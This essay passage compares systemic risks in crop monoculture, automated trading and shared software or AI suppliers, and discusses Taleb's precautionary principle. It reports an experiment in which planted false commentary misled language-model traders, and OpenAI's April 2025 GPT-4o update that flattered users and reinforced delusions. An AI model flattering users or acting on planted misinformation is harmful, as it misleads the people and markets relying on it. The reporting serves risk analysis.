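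Whether the famine counts as ruin depends on the scale considered. It did not threaten humanity, and Ireland survived as a society, so it falls short of the global ruin to which the paper limits its principle. Yet it comes closer than most disasters. Yoshida and colleagues noted that, more than 160 years later, Ireland's population was still less than three-quarters of its level in the early 1840s. The paper also allows that ruin may occur "at some scale", and on a national scale the losses were permanent in many respects.

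The famine supports the paper's warning about uniform crops but not its defense of traditional ones. The paper presents the potato as the product of long, local tinkering, but those potatoes were the ones that failed, and the microbe that destroyed them had evolved without human design.

### The American corn blight of 1970

The next case involved a modern seed industry, but still no genetic engineering. Companies produce hybrid corn seed by crossing two parent lines, and they must keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which hold the male flowers. From the early 1960s, companies saved that labour by using plants with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and this type prevented the plants from making working pollen. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that it was in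 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn by 1970.

When breeders adopted the cytoplasm, they didn't know that it also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of a fungus that had previously done little damage in the United States. The first American signs appeared in scattered fields in 1969, although *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) says the strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961.

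Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, saw the danger before the main outbreak, but by the time he wrote about it in the spring of 1970, the seed was already in storage. Shike's *When the Corn Died* recounts his observation that American hybrids came from many different parent lines but had "essentially uniform" cytoplasm. The crop appeared varied because the hybrids differed in many other ways.

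The blight spread north from Florida and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Bauer estimates that blight and drought together cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 per cent, from a forecast of 4.8 billion. Bruns puts the cost at $1 billion. Shike puts the loss higher, at 25 per cent of the crop, but Pataky (2020) puts the fall in average yield from the year before at 16 per cent, close to Bauer's estimate.

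Even if the blight caused all of the loss Bauer reports, about five-sixths of the vulnerable corn survived. The fungus needed warm, damp weather, and dry conditions held it back in the western Corn Belt. Maps in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) show heavy losses in the southeast, partly offset by normal or good yields in the north and west. A long-run comparison in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) shows a smaller national loss than in some other bad years. The crop's uniformity made a much larger loss possible, and the weather partly determined the actual loss.

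Farmers harvested record yields in 1971, partly because they planted more resistant seed than experts had expected, especially in areas that had suffered the year before. But companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half the crop, and the fungus had survived the winter. Bauer attributes the record mostly to the weather, which was cool and dry at the critical time. By 1972 companies had replaced the vulnerable seed, and Pataky reports an average yield 10 per cent above any earlier record.

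The blight was therefore a common shock with a quick recovery, and clearly not ruin. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* attributes it to bad luck with a useful technology and rejects the usual story of a catastrophic mistake by breeders. The timing certainly involved some bad luck, but companies had made the country depend on that luck by spreading one untested weakness through most of the crop.

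The case strongly supports Taleb and colleagues on one point. Farmers grew corn with the Texas cytoplasm for years without serious trouble, and each good harvest made it look safer, but those harvests were mostly evidence that a fungus to which it was vulnerable had not yet arrived.

### The biologists' objections

The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, reads the paper as predicting that modified genes will spread into other crops and make them so attractive that farmers everywhere plant the same thing, and that a new disease will then destroy the world's food supply. The group argues that almost none of these steps would lead to the next.

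The group knows of no way for genes to move on the scale required. No crop variety grows everywhere, since each has to suit the local temperature, soil and day length, and adapting a plant to a new region takes changes in many genes. Most strains of plant disease are also limited to particular conditions. If a disease did break out, farmers could use chemical protection while breeders developed resistant varieties. The group adds that if a world-dominating crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce one too.

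Steven Novella makes a similar point about wild ecosystems in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2014). He considers invasive species much riskier than modified crops. Invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but it then settles into a new balance rather than collapsing. He also complains that the paper leaves out the risks of the alternatives, because farmers without modified crops might need more land, fertiliser or pesticide.

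These objections make a worldwide crop failure much less plausible. The famine and the corn blight fit them well, since the harm from both diseases varied widely from place to place. But the Parrott Lab is too confident in saying that widespread crop failures from disease "disappeared decades ago". The American recovery in 1971 depended partly on the weather, and there was not enough resistant seed for the whole crop that year. The critics also address only the pathways they can describe, while Taleb and colleagues worry about effects on health and ecosystems that no one has thought of yet.

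Large reviews of the evidence have been mostly reassuring. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. They did regard resistant weeds and insects as a major problem for farmers. An earlier review by Klümper and Qaim found that modified crops had on average reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent and raised yields by 22 per cent, but it measured benefits to farmers and did not look for rare disasters.

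### What could count as evidence of safety

Taleb and colleagues would not accept a good safety record as an answer, because a few decades without ruin are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

Fields of modified crops with the same added gene are not fully independent trials. If the gene has a hidden flaw, a million fields may reveal little more about it than a thousand would. The corn record of the 1960s was misleading for this reason. A supporter of modified crops might count fields instead of years, treating each field in each season as a separate trial, which would make the record look very strong because farmers have planted so many. The authors reason in the same way about the earth's natural variations.

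Evidence about how harm would happen is more useful than a count of uneventful years, and researchers can gather it without waiting for a catastrophe. They could plant a modified crop beside its wild relatives in an isolated plot and see whether the new gene spreads or dies out over several generations. They could also withdraw a variety from one district and check later whether its genes had disappeared. If a crop has no wild relatives in a region, its pollen cannot fertilise wild plants there. Reassuring results like these would each make a particular route to global harm less likely.

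There may always be another route to systemic harm, but that is equally true of a new potato variety from a traditional breeder. If no test of any route can count against the claim of systemic risk, the claim does not help distinguish modified crops from conventional ones. Precaution would then have to cover all new crops or rest on something other than evidence.

People also disagree about who should judge such evidence. Taleb and colleagues compare biologists who defend modified crops to carpenters asked about a gambler's chances at roulette, a question they say belongs to an expert in probability. Gelman liked the comparison, but one of his readers answered that knowing how a roulette wheel was built helps in finding out whether it is fair. The reader has the better argument, because the dispute is mainly about how genes and diseases spread. The mathematics of ruin can be used to work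 out what follows if a crop can cause global collapse, but not to establish whether it can.

### Questions for other technologies

The verdicts and the two crop failures suggest four questions that apply to any technology.

| | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Irish potatoes, 1840s | US corn, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the danger spread by itself? | Radiation can drift but does not multiply | Seeds and pollen can multiply, though critics doubt they would go far | Yes, the blight multiplied | Yes, the fungus multiplied |
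| Can people recall it? | They can shut reactors, but waste remains | They can change the seed, but perhaps not remove genes from wild plants | No, and they had no resistant potatoes | They replaced the seed by 1972, but could not recall the fungus |
| How uniform is it? | It depends on how many reactors share a design | Many varieties may share one added gene | Very uniform | 85 to 90 per cent had the same cytoplasm |
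| How far did or could the harm reach? | One region, unless accidents coincide or waste builds up | In dispute | Much of Europe, with mass death in Ireland | Much of the eastern United States, for one season |

In both crop failures, the damage spread even though the crop itself did not. Corn with the Texas cytoplasm stayed where farmers planted it, while a fungus carried the damage from field to field. Assessing whether a technology can cause a spreading harm therefore means asking both whether it can copy itself and what could exploit its weaknesses.

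A recall also needs a replacement. Farmers in 1971 could stop buying vulnerable seed only to the extent that safe seed was for sale. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* records that South African breeders withdrew the Texas cytoplasm from their programmes after an outbreak there in 1974. They could do so because other kinds of corn were available, whereas an Irish family with one small plot of potatoes had no alternative.

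Uniformity is easy to miss because varieties or brands that are counted separately may share a component. Hooker found such uniformity in the cytoplasm of hybrids that differed in most other ways. The same check would apply to AI products, which may have different names but run on one model.

The hardest question is when a harm stops being local. The paper gives no threshold, but the crop failures suggest a practical one. A harm stays manageable while the people and places it misses can make up for the loss. In 1970, good harvests in the north and west offset part of the damage elsewhere, and Americans had other food. The Irish poor had far fewer alternatives, so the loss of one crop became a national disaster. The threshold depends on people's reserves and substitutes as well as the size of the technology, so it can fall when those reserves or substitutes shrink, even if the technology does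 not grow.

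## Automated trading and language-model traders

Automated traders can spread a failure within minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in 36 minutes. The programs involved were much simpler than language models, but many of them reacted to the same falling prices at once. Regulators had records of trades to the second, which show in unusual detail how the failure passed from one automated system to another and what stopped it.

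### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. The main share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent from the day before when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held.

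The company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But high volume does not always mean that there are many buyers. If other traders buy 10,000 contracts and quickly sell them on to one another, the volume doubles to 20,000, and the program's target for the next minute rises from 900 contracts to 1,800. An earlier sale of as many contracts by the company, done partly by hand and with attention to the price, took more than five hours.

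By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. In the last stage of the fall, sales of just 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market. By then the E-mini had lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes.

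The fall spread because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap E-mini and sold the shares in the index, which pushed those shares down too. Many of the almost 8,000 securities that traded that day fell by 5, 10 or even 15 per cent. Stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level, added to the selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

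Most prices soon returned to normal. The E-mini rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes and had nearly regained its earlier level by 3:08 p.m. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) thought in *The Flash Crash* that such events probably do little to impair the market's ability to allocate resources and risks.

They also examined high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit". Five years later, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel.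 An inspector who tested any one of these trading programs beforehand would have had little chance of predicting their combined effect.

### How a trading halt contains a fall

A fall in prices can trigger sales that lower prices further. If each fall triggers another half as large, an initial fall of 1 per cent is followed by falls of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. If each fall triggers another 0.8 times as large, the total is 5 per cent, and at 0.95 times it is 20 per cent. If each fall is at least as large as the one before, prices keep dropping until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

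At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's systems automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange executes no trades. Without trades, the price can't fall and trigger more stop-loss orders. Buyers also get time to notice that the price is low. When trading resumed, the E-mini steadied and then rose. The price might have turned anyway, but the pause came at the lowest point of the day.

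Regulators took months to establish why prices were falling, but the pause worked without that knowledge. This is an advantage over safeguards that require someone to foresee the particular failure. But the pause covered only one market, and some shares went on falling after the E-mini began to recover. American exchanges also had *circuit breakers*, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall in the market. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* notes that none came into play on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a fall of 10 per cent.

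Regulators then extended the halts. On 10 June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for single shares (White & Case, *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*). It replaced them with the "limit up-limit down" plan, described in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012). If a large company's share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody may normally trade it below $95 or above $105. If offers stay at the limit for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20 per cent. Falls of 7 or 13 per cent stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they come late in the afternoon, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the day.

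The new market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread in the United States. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records four halts in ten days. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within one second of the market opening, triggering a halt, and ended the day down 12 per cent. The halt was not meant to prevent this loss, because the pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less.

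The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging their own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, and that on balance the halts helped to steady the market. The rules for single securities have a weaker record. Encyclopedia.pub describes them as inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds again diverged from the value of what the funds owned.

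A trading halt can contain a fall in share prices because all the trades pass through a few exchanges, which can refuse to complete them. For the halt to work, there must also be people who will buy when trading resumes, and they will buy only if they judge the situation differently from those who were selling.

### Why correlated errors do not average out

A market normally has many traders, some of whom overvalue a share while others undervalue it. With enough traders, these mistakes nearly cancel, but they cancel less when they are more correlated.

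Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error averages zero over time and has variance s², a measure of how widely it varies. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two agents, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. To find the variance of the group's average error, add up the variances of all N agents, add the shared variation r·s² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and divide by N²:

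[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

As N grows, (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero, because it comes from the part of each agent's error that the others don't share, and these separate errors tend to cancel out. The other term, r·s², comes from the error the agents have in common. It stays the same however many agents join, because the number of pairs of agents grows about as fast as the N² by which that number is divided.

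For example, let each agent's estimate typically miss by £10, so that s² is 100, and compare unrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.3. The typical error of the group's average, which is the square root of its variance, is:

| Number of agents | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £5.54 |
| 10,000 | £0.10 | £5.48 |
| 1,000,000 | £0.01 | £5.48 |

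The average estimate of 10,000 agents is a hundred times as accurate as a single agent's if their errors are independent, but less than twice as accurate if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, adding another 990,000 agents makes almost no difference.

The formula also implies a limit on the harm that correlation can do by itself. Even if every agent makes the same error, the average is only as wrong as a single agent. Correlation becomes dangerous when identical agents replace traders whose errors used to cancel out, or when the agents' shared error moves prices and the new prices trigger more trades.

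### Language models as traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation among real language models. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, its recent price movements and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then removed the part of each trade that the price gap explained. The remainder represents the error in the formula, although some of it may be a sensible response to other information.

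The remainders were correlated, and more strongly for pairs of models that scored well on two general measures of capability, neither of which tests knowledge of finance. Depending on the measure, a pair's average capability explained 47 or 58 per cent of the differences in correlation. Whether the same company made both models had no statistically significant effect.

The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021. The researchers calculated that averaging over a very large number of models could not lower the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Adding models therefore removes at most about half of the variance. Choosing models from several companies might not help much either, just as buying corn seed from several companies did not protect American farmers in 1970.

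These results come from only seven models, which form 21 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each model belongs to six of them. With so little data, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of sharing a provider. The correlation could also be lower in actual use, because averaging five answers removes some of the randomness that would make two agents differ when each acts only once.

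The floor can fall even when correlation rises. If a better model reduced s² from 0.04 to 0.02 and raised r from 0.3 to 0.5, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on which change is larger. They show that correlation rises with capability, but not that the floor does.

They also put three models from Anthropic and Google into a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. The higher the share of language-model agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The agents' similarity helped because they all recognised the mispricing and traded to correct it.

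The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When only language-model agents traded, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of only random traders. All three models had always traded in the direction that corrected the price when the commentary was neutral, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 42 per cent of the time with the false commentary.

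This was a severe test because all eight messages told the agents to distrust the estimate that contradicted the commentary, though they could still see it. The market also had no better-informed investors who could profit by buying when the agents sold too cheaply. The researchers ran each condition only three times, or five without commentary. Even so, the result shows that agents which make a market more accurate on ordinary days can make it much less accurate when they all believe the same false information, a risk that a regulator would miss by looking only at ordinary days.

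### Automated wealth advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026), a study by an independent researcher, simulates what might happen if millions of people let AI agents manage their savings. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the correlation between the agents' views partly from the floor that Ross and colleagues had measured, so the two studies are not independent evidence on that point.

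Each simulated agent manages one client's money across 20 large American shares, whose price movements come from real data for 1990 to 2022. It predicts which shares will do well and applies automatic safety rules. Half of the agents sell when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 per cent of them halve their client's holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. The agents' trades move prices, which can trigger the same rules for other clients.

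Kohli measures fragility by the size of the five-day market fall that the agents themselves cause, using the level exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. This fall is 0.62 per cent when agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they manage 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. At each share, the fall is about one and a half to two times as large as it would be if the same advice came from an older kind of automated adviser that reviews each client once a month.

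Supervisors could not observe all the agents' rules, so Kohli also built a warning index from figures they might obtain. It combines the agents' total trades, market volatility and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. In tests on 240 simulated economies, the index calculated from the first half of each run explained 56 per cent of the variation in fragility in the second half, while the concentration of AI providers explained none.

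That result is surprising, because the agents' views were very similar. With one provider serving 80.5 per cent of users, a figure Kohli took from data on chatbot use, the whole population of agents varied as much as about two independent investors would. But these shared views mostly moved money from one share to another. The agents sold the whole market at once only when their safety rules told them to. Kohli therefore tested changes to the rules as well as to the models, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market:

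| Change | Effect on the extreme fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personal advice | 6 per cent larger |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12 per cent larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24 per cent smaller |
| A cap on agents' trades on days of heavy trading by agents | 35 per cent smaller |
| Safety rules that differ between clients | 52 per cent smaller |
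| The last three together | 63 per cent smaller |

The last three changes together had no measurable cost to clients. Each client still has a safety rule, but the rules no longer all trigger at the same time.

Having several providers helped when one of them failed. A false signal that reached only the dominant provider's agents lowered the market by up to 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. The number of providers made almost no difference when the signal reached all of them. This agrees with the false-commentary test by Ross and colleagues, in which the agents all relied on the same information.

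Kohli also replayed past crises. If such agents had managed 10 per cent of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's fall of about 40 per cent by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they would have made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and bought again before the end. The agents were therefore most dangerous in fast crashes. Both replays depend on assumptions about how other investors would react, and the model does not represent those investors individually. Some might buy from the agents at low prices, and others might sell ahead of them.

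### When a market would need precaution

Financial authorities have raised similar concerns. Kohli reports that supervisors, including the Bank of England in April 2025, have identified herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability. Ross and colleagues warn that firms using similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs, citing a December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

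Correlated trading is a systemic risk, which puts it in the fourth quadrant of the 2014 paper's grid, where the paper calls for precaution. But the harm has usually been recoverable, so it does not amount to ruin. In the 2010 flash crash, most prices recovered within the hour. Investors who sold at the bottom did not automatically recover their losses, but exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, and FOW reports that the SEC was working with them to do this faster and more consistently. Risk management suits recoverable harm like this. Trading halts, trading limits and varied safety rules reduce it, and regulators can adjust these measures after each episode.

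The case for precaution would become much stronger if trading halts stopped working. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a trading firm's proposal for improving the rules, points out that American share and futures markets have no coordinated halts outside normal trading hours. Agents can trade all night, so that gap would matter more as their share of trading grew. Agents could also weaken a halt that covers every market. A 15-minute pause helps because people reconsider and some decide to buy. If nearly all the traders were similar models reading the same false commentary, they might resume selling as soon as the market reopened.

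In one of Kohli's tests, the simulated investors on the other side withdrew much more sharply under stress, and one of three economies collapsed, with prices moving further and further from their true values. The three economies in which agents spread out their trades, followed varied rules and faced a cap all remained stable. This is a single failure in a simplified model, but it shows that recovery depends on somebody being willing and able to trade against the agents.

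Losses could also spread beyond the market. If agents at many banks stopped lending in response to the same falling prices, a crash of a few minutes could bankrupt firms that had nothing to do with trading, and a recovery in share prices would not bring them back. The damage would be even harder to repair if the banks no longer had staff who could do the work without the agents, or if a supplier outage stopped the agents just when they were needed to buy. Two economists at the Federal Reserve have modelled irreversible harm from shared AI models, but neither the flash crash nor the 2020 halts are an example of it.

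Even such a collapse would more likely cause a depression than global ruin, and Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary rule for global ruin. The risk could still justify narrower precautions. Regulators could cap the share of trading that AI agents handle and raise the cap only after firms show, in joint tests with false information and few outside buyers, that the market recovers when trading resumes. Firms would then bear the burden of proof for each increase in scale, while small deployments would continue under the ordinary rules.

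## Faulty updates at shared software and AI suppliers

A stock exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through it. A software supplier can have similar control over its customers' computers, and it sometimes stops them by mistake. Such a supplier is a *shared dependency*, a service that many users rely on, so its failure affects them all.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so a serious error there crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly updates Falcon with small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of computers.

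CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 fields in this type of file and the 20 values Falcon supplied to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm while the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon didn't need to look up a value. The new file required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

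CrowdStrike had tested this type of file, but always with a wildcard in the last field. Four earlier files had worked on customers' machines in March and April, and the company took this as a reason to trust the next one, but none of the four had used the last field. Their success was therefore weak evidence of safety, like the good corn harvests of the 1960s before the blight arrived.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from banking and health care (Insurance Journal, 2024). In ITPro's *The AWS outage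 brought much of the web to its knees*, an industry adviser cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage cost the British economy £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. This second-hand figure for one country gives only a rough idea of the worldwide loss.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the update.

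CrowdStrike already used *staged release* for Falcon's program code, which went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It did not do this for the small files, which have to arrive quickly to be useful against new attacks. It now sends each file to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one, and customers can choose when and where to install the files. If 1 per cent of the affected computers had received the July file first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. But computers in later groups wait longer for protection.

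### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find the address of DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this happened. Three copies of a program keep the addresses up to date, each in a separate location, so that the others can continue if one stops, but this also allows the copies to interfere with each other. That night one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old lists. The deletion left DynamoDB with no address, and none of the copies could install a new list.

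Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. A system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and when it tried to reconnect, the attempts timed out before it could complete them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic check wrongly flagged healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers switched off automatic removal.

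The failure affected 141 AWS services, according to IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025*. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received more than 11 million reports, according to SBS. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, an AWS data service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any region, because the software checked those logins in Virginia.

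AWS then switched off the address-updating programs worldwide. Keeping them off until AWS had fixed the fault and made them safe was a precautionary measure, but it covered only one tool, and the rest of the cloud kept running.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also develop a fault while its service runs normally. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), though not necessarily all of them received a harmful reply.

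OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Flattery can raise user ratings even though it is a fault, so it counted as an improvement in the test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

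The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday, three days after the release began. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. Users had nothing to repair, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. But OpenAI could not undo what people had done on the model's advice, such as quitting a job or cutting ties with a relative.

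| | CrowdStrike update | AWS outage | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 8.5 million computers | 141 AWS services and their users | Up to 500 million users |
| Time to detection | Less than 78 minutes | 50 minutes to find the source | About 3 days |
| Time to withdrawal or correction | 78 minutes | Just over 2.5 hours | About 5 days |
| Time to restore service | Up to 10 days for 99 per cent | About 14.5 hours | No interruption |

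The GPT-4o fault took longest to detect because the service still appeared to work. A computer crash is obvious, but a person who receives a flattering answer may be pleased and not notice a fault. OpenAI has since said it will hold back a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good.

### How concentrated AI supply is

AWS has about 30 per cent of the cloud market, and with Microsoft and Google it has nearly two-thirds, according to ITPro. All three had outages in 2025 (CRN, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025*, 2025). AI products depend heavily on these companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which major cloud providers supply general AI capabilities, other firms adapt them, and the final user may not know what risks the earlier firms have built in. A bank could buy from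 two software companies without knowing that both use the same model.

The concentration of model providers is harder to measure. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) gives about 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini, more than 20 million paid seats for Microsoft's Copilot and more than 300,000 business customers for Anthropic. Market shares can't be calculated from these figures because they count different things and many people use several services. The 80.5 per cent that Kohli used for the largest chatbot provider is a share of use, which does not show how much users depend on the service. An outage matters little to someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but could badly disrupt a clinic that uses one to sort urgent cases.

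### AI outages and a suspension in 2026

In June 2026, users lost access to Gemini for about seven hours, and Google took almost 15 hours to restore it fully. Copilot had an outage of nearly four and a half hours the same month. On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Microsoft's cloud also had problems, but dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reports a common cause only as speculation. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* reports complaints from more than 70 countries. These complaints are evidence that the problems were widespread, but they don't show how much important work stopped.

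A cloud failure in May provides clearer evidence of harm to a dependent business. Equipment overheated at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia, disrupting the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for about seven hours. The failure also affected SageMaker, which AWS customers use to build and run AI models.

The longest interruption followed export controls that the American government imposed on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. Its other models remained available, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), so customers could use those instead if they were good enough for the job.

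The suspension covered the two models wherever customers bought them. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that access through AWS, Google and Microsoft would return after access through Anthropic itself. A company that had bought Fable 5 from two cloud providers as a precaution would have lost access through both.

### When staged release, rollback and a second supplier fail

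Staged release works only if a fault becomes visible before the next stage. Suppose a supplier updates 1 per cent of its users on Monday, 10 per cent on Tuesday and everyone on Wednesday. A fault that shows within an hour reaches 1 per cent of users, one that takes a day and a half reaches 10 per cent, and one that takes three days reaches everyone. According to IncidentHub, Microsoft had this problem on 29 October 2025, when an incompatible configuration reached most sites in one of its networks before the effects became visible.

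A small test group may also miss a rare fault. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one such conversation. If one did appear, someone would still have to recognise the advice as dangerous.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version that worked. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had the previous version. A developer cannot do this if it has deleted the old model, and it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded to their own machines. If a company replaces its claims department with an AI system and the staff leave, it also cannot return to the old arrangement when the system fails.

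A second supplier helps if it does not fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two AI suppliers are each down one day in 1,000. If their outages are independent, both are down on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If half of each supplier's outages come from a cloud they share, both are down about once every five and a half years. Even with separate clouds, models from different companies can make the same errors, as they did in the trading experiments.

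Spreading an application over several regions of one cloud can also keep it running when one region fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026). But one event can hit neighbouring regions together. CRN reported that strikes in March 2026, during the war with Iran, damaged an AWS site in the United Arab Emirates and put the company's Bahrain region offline. A business with its main system in one country and its backup in the other could have lost both.

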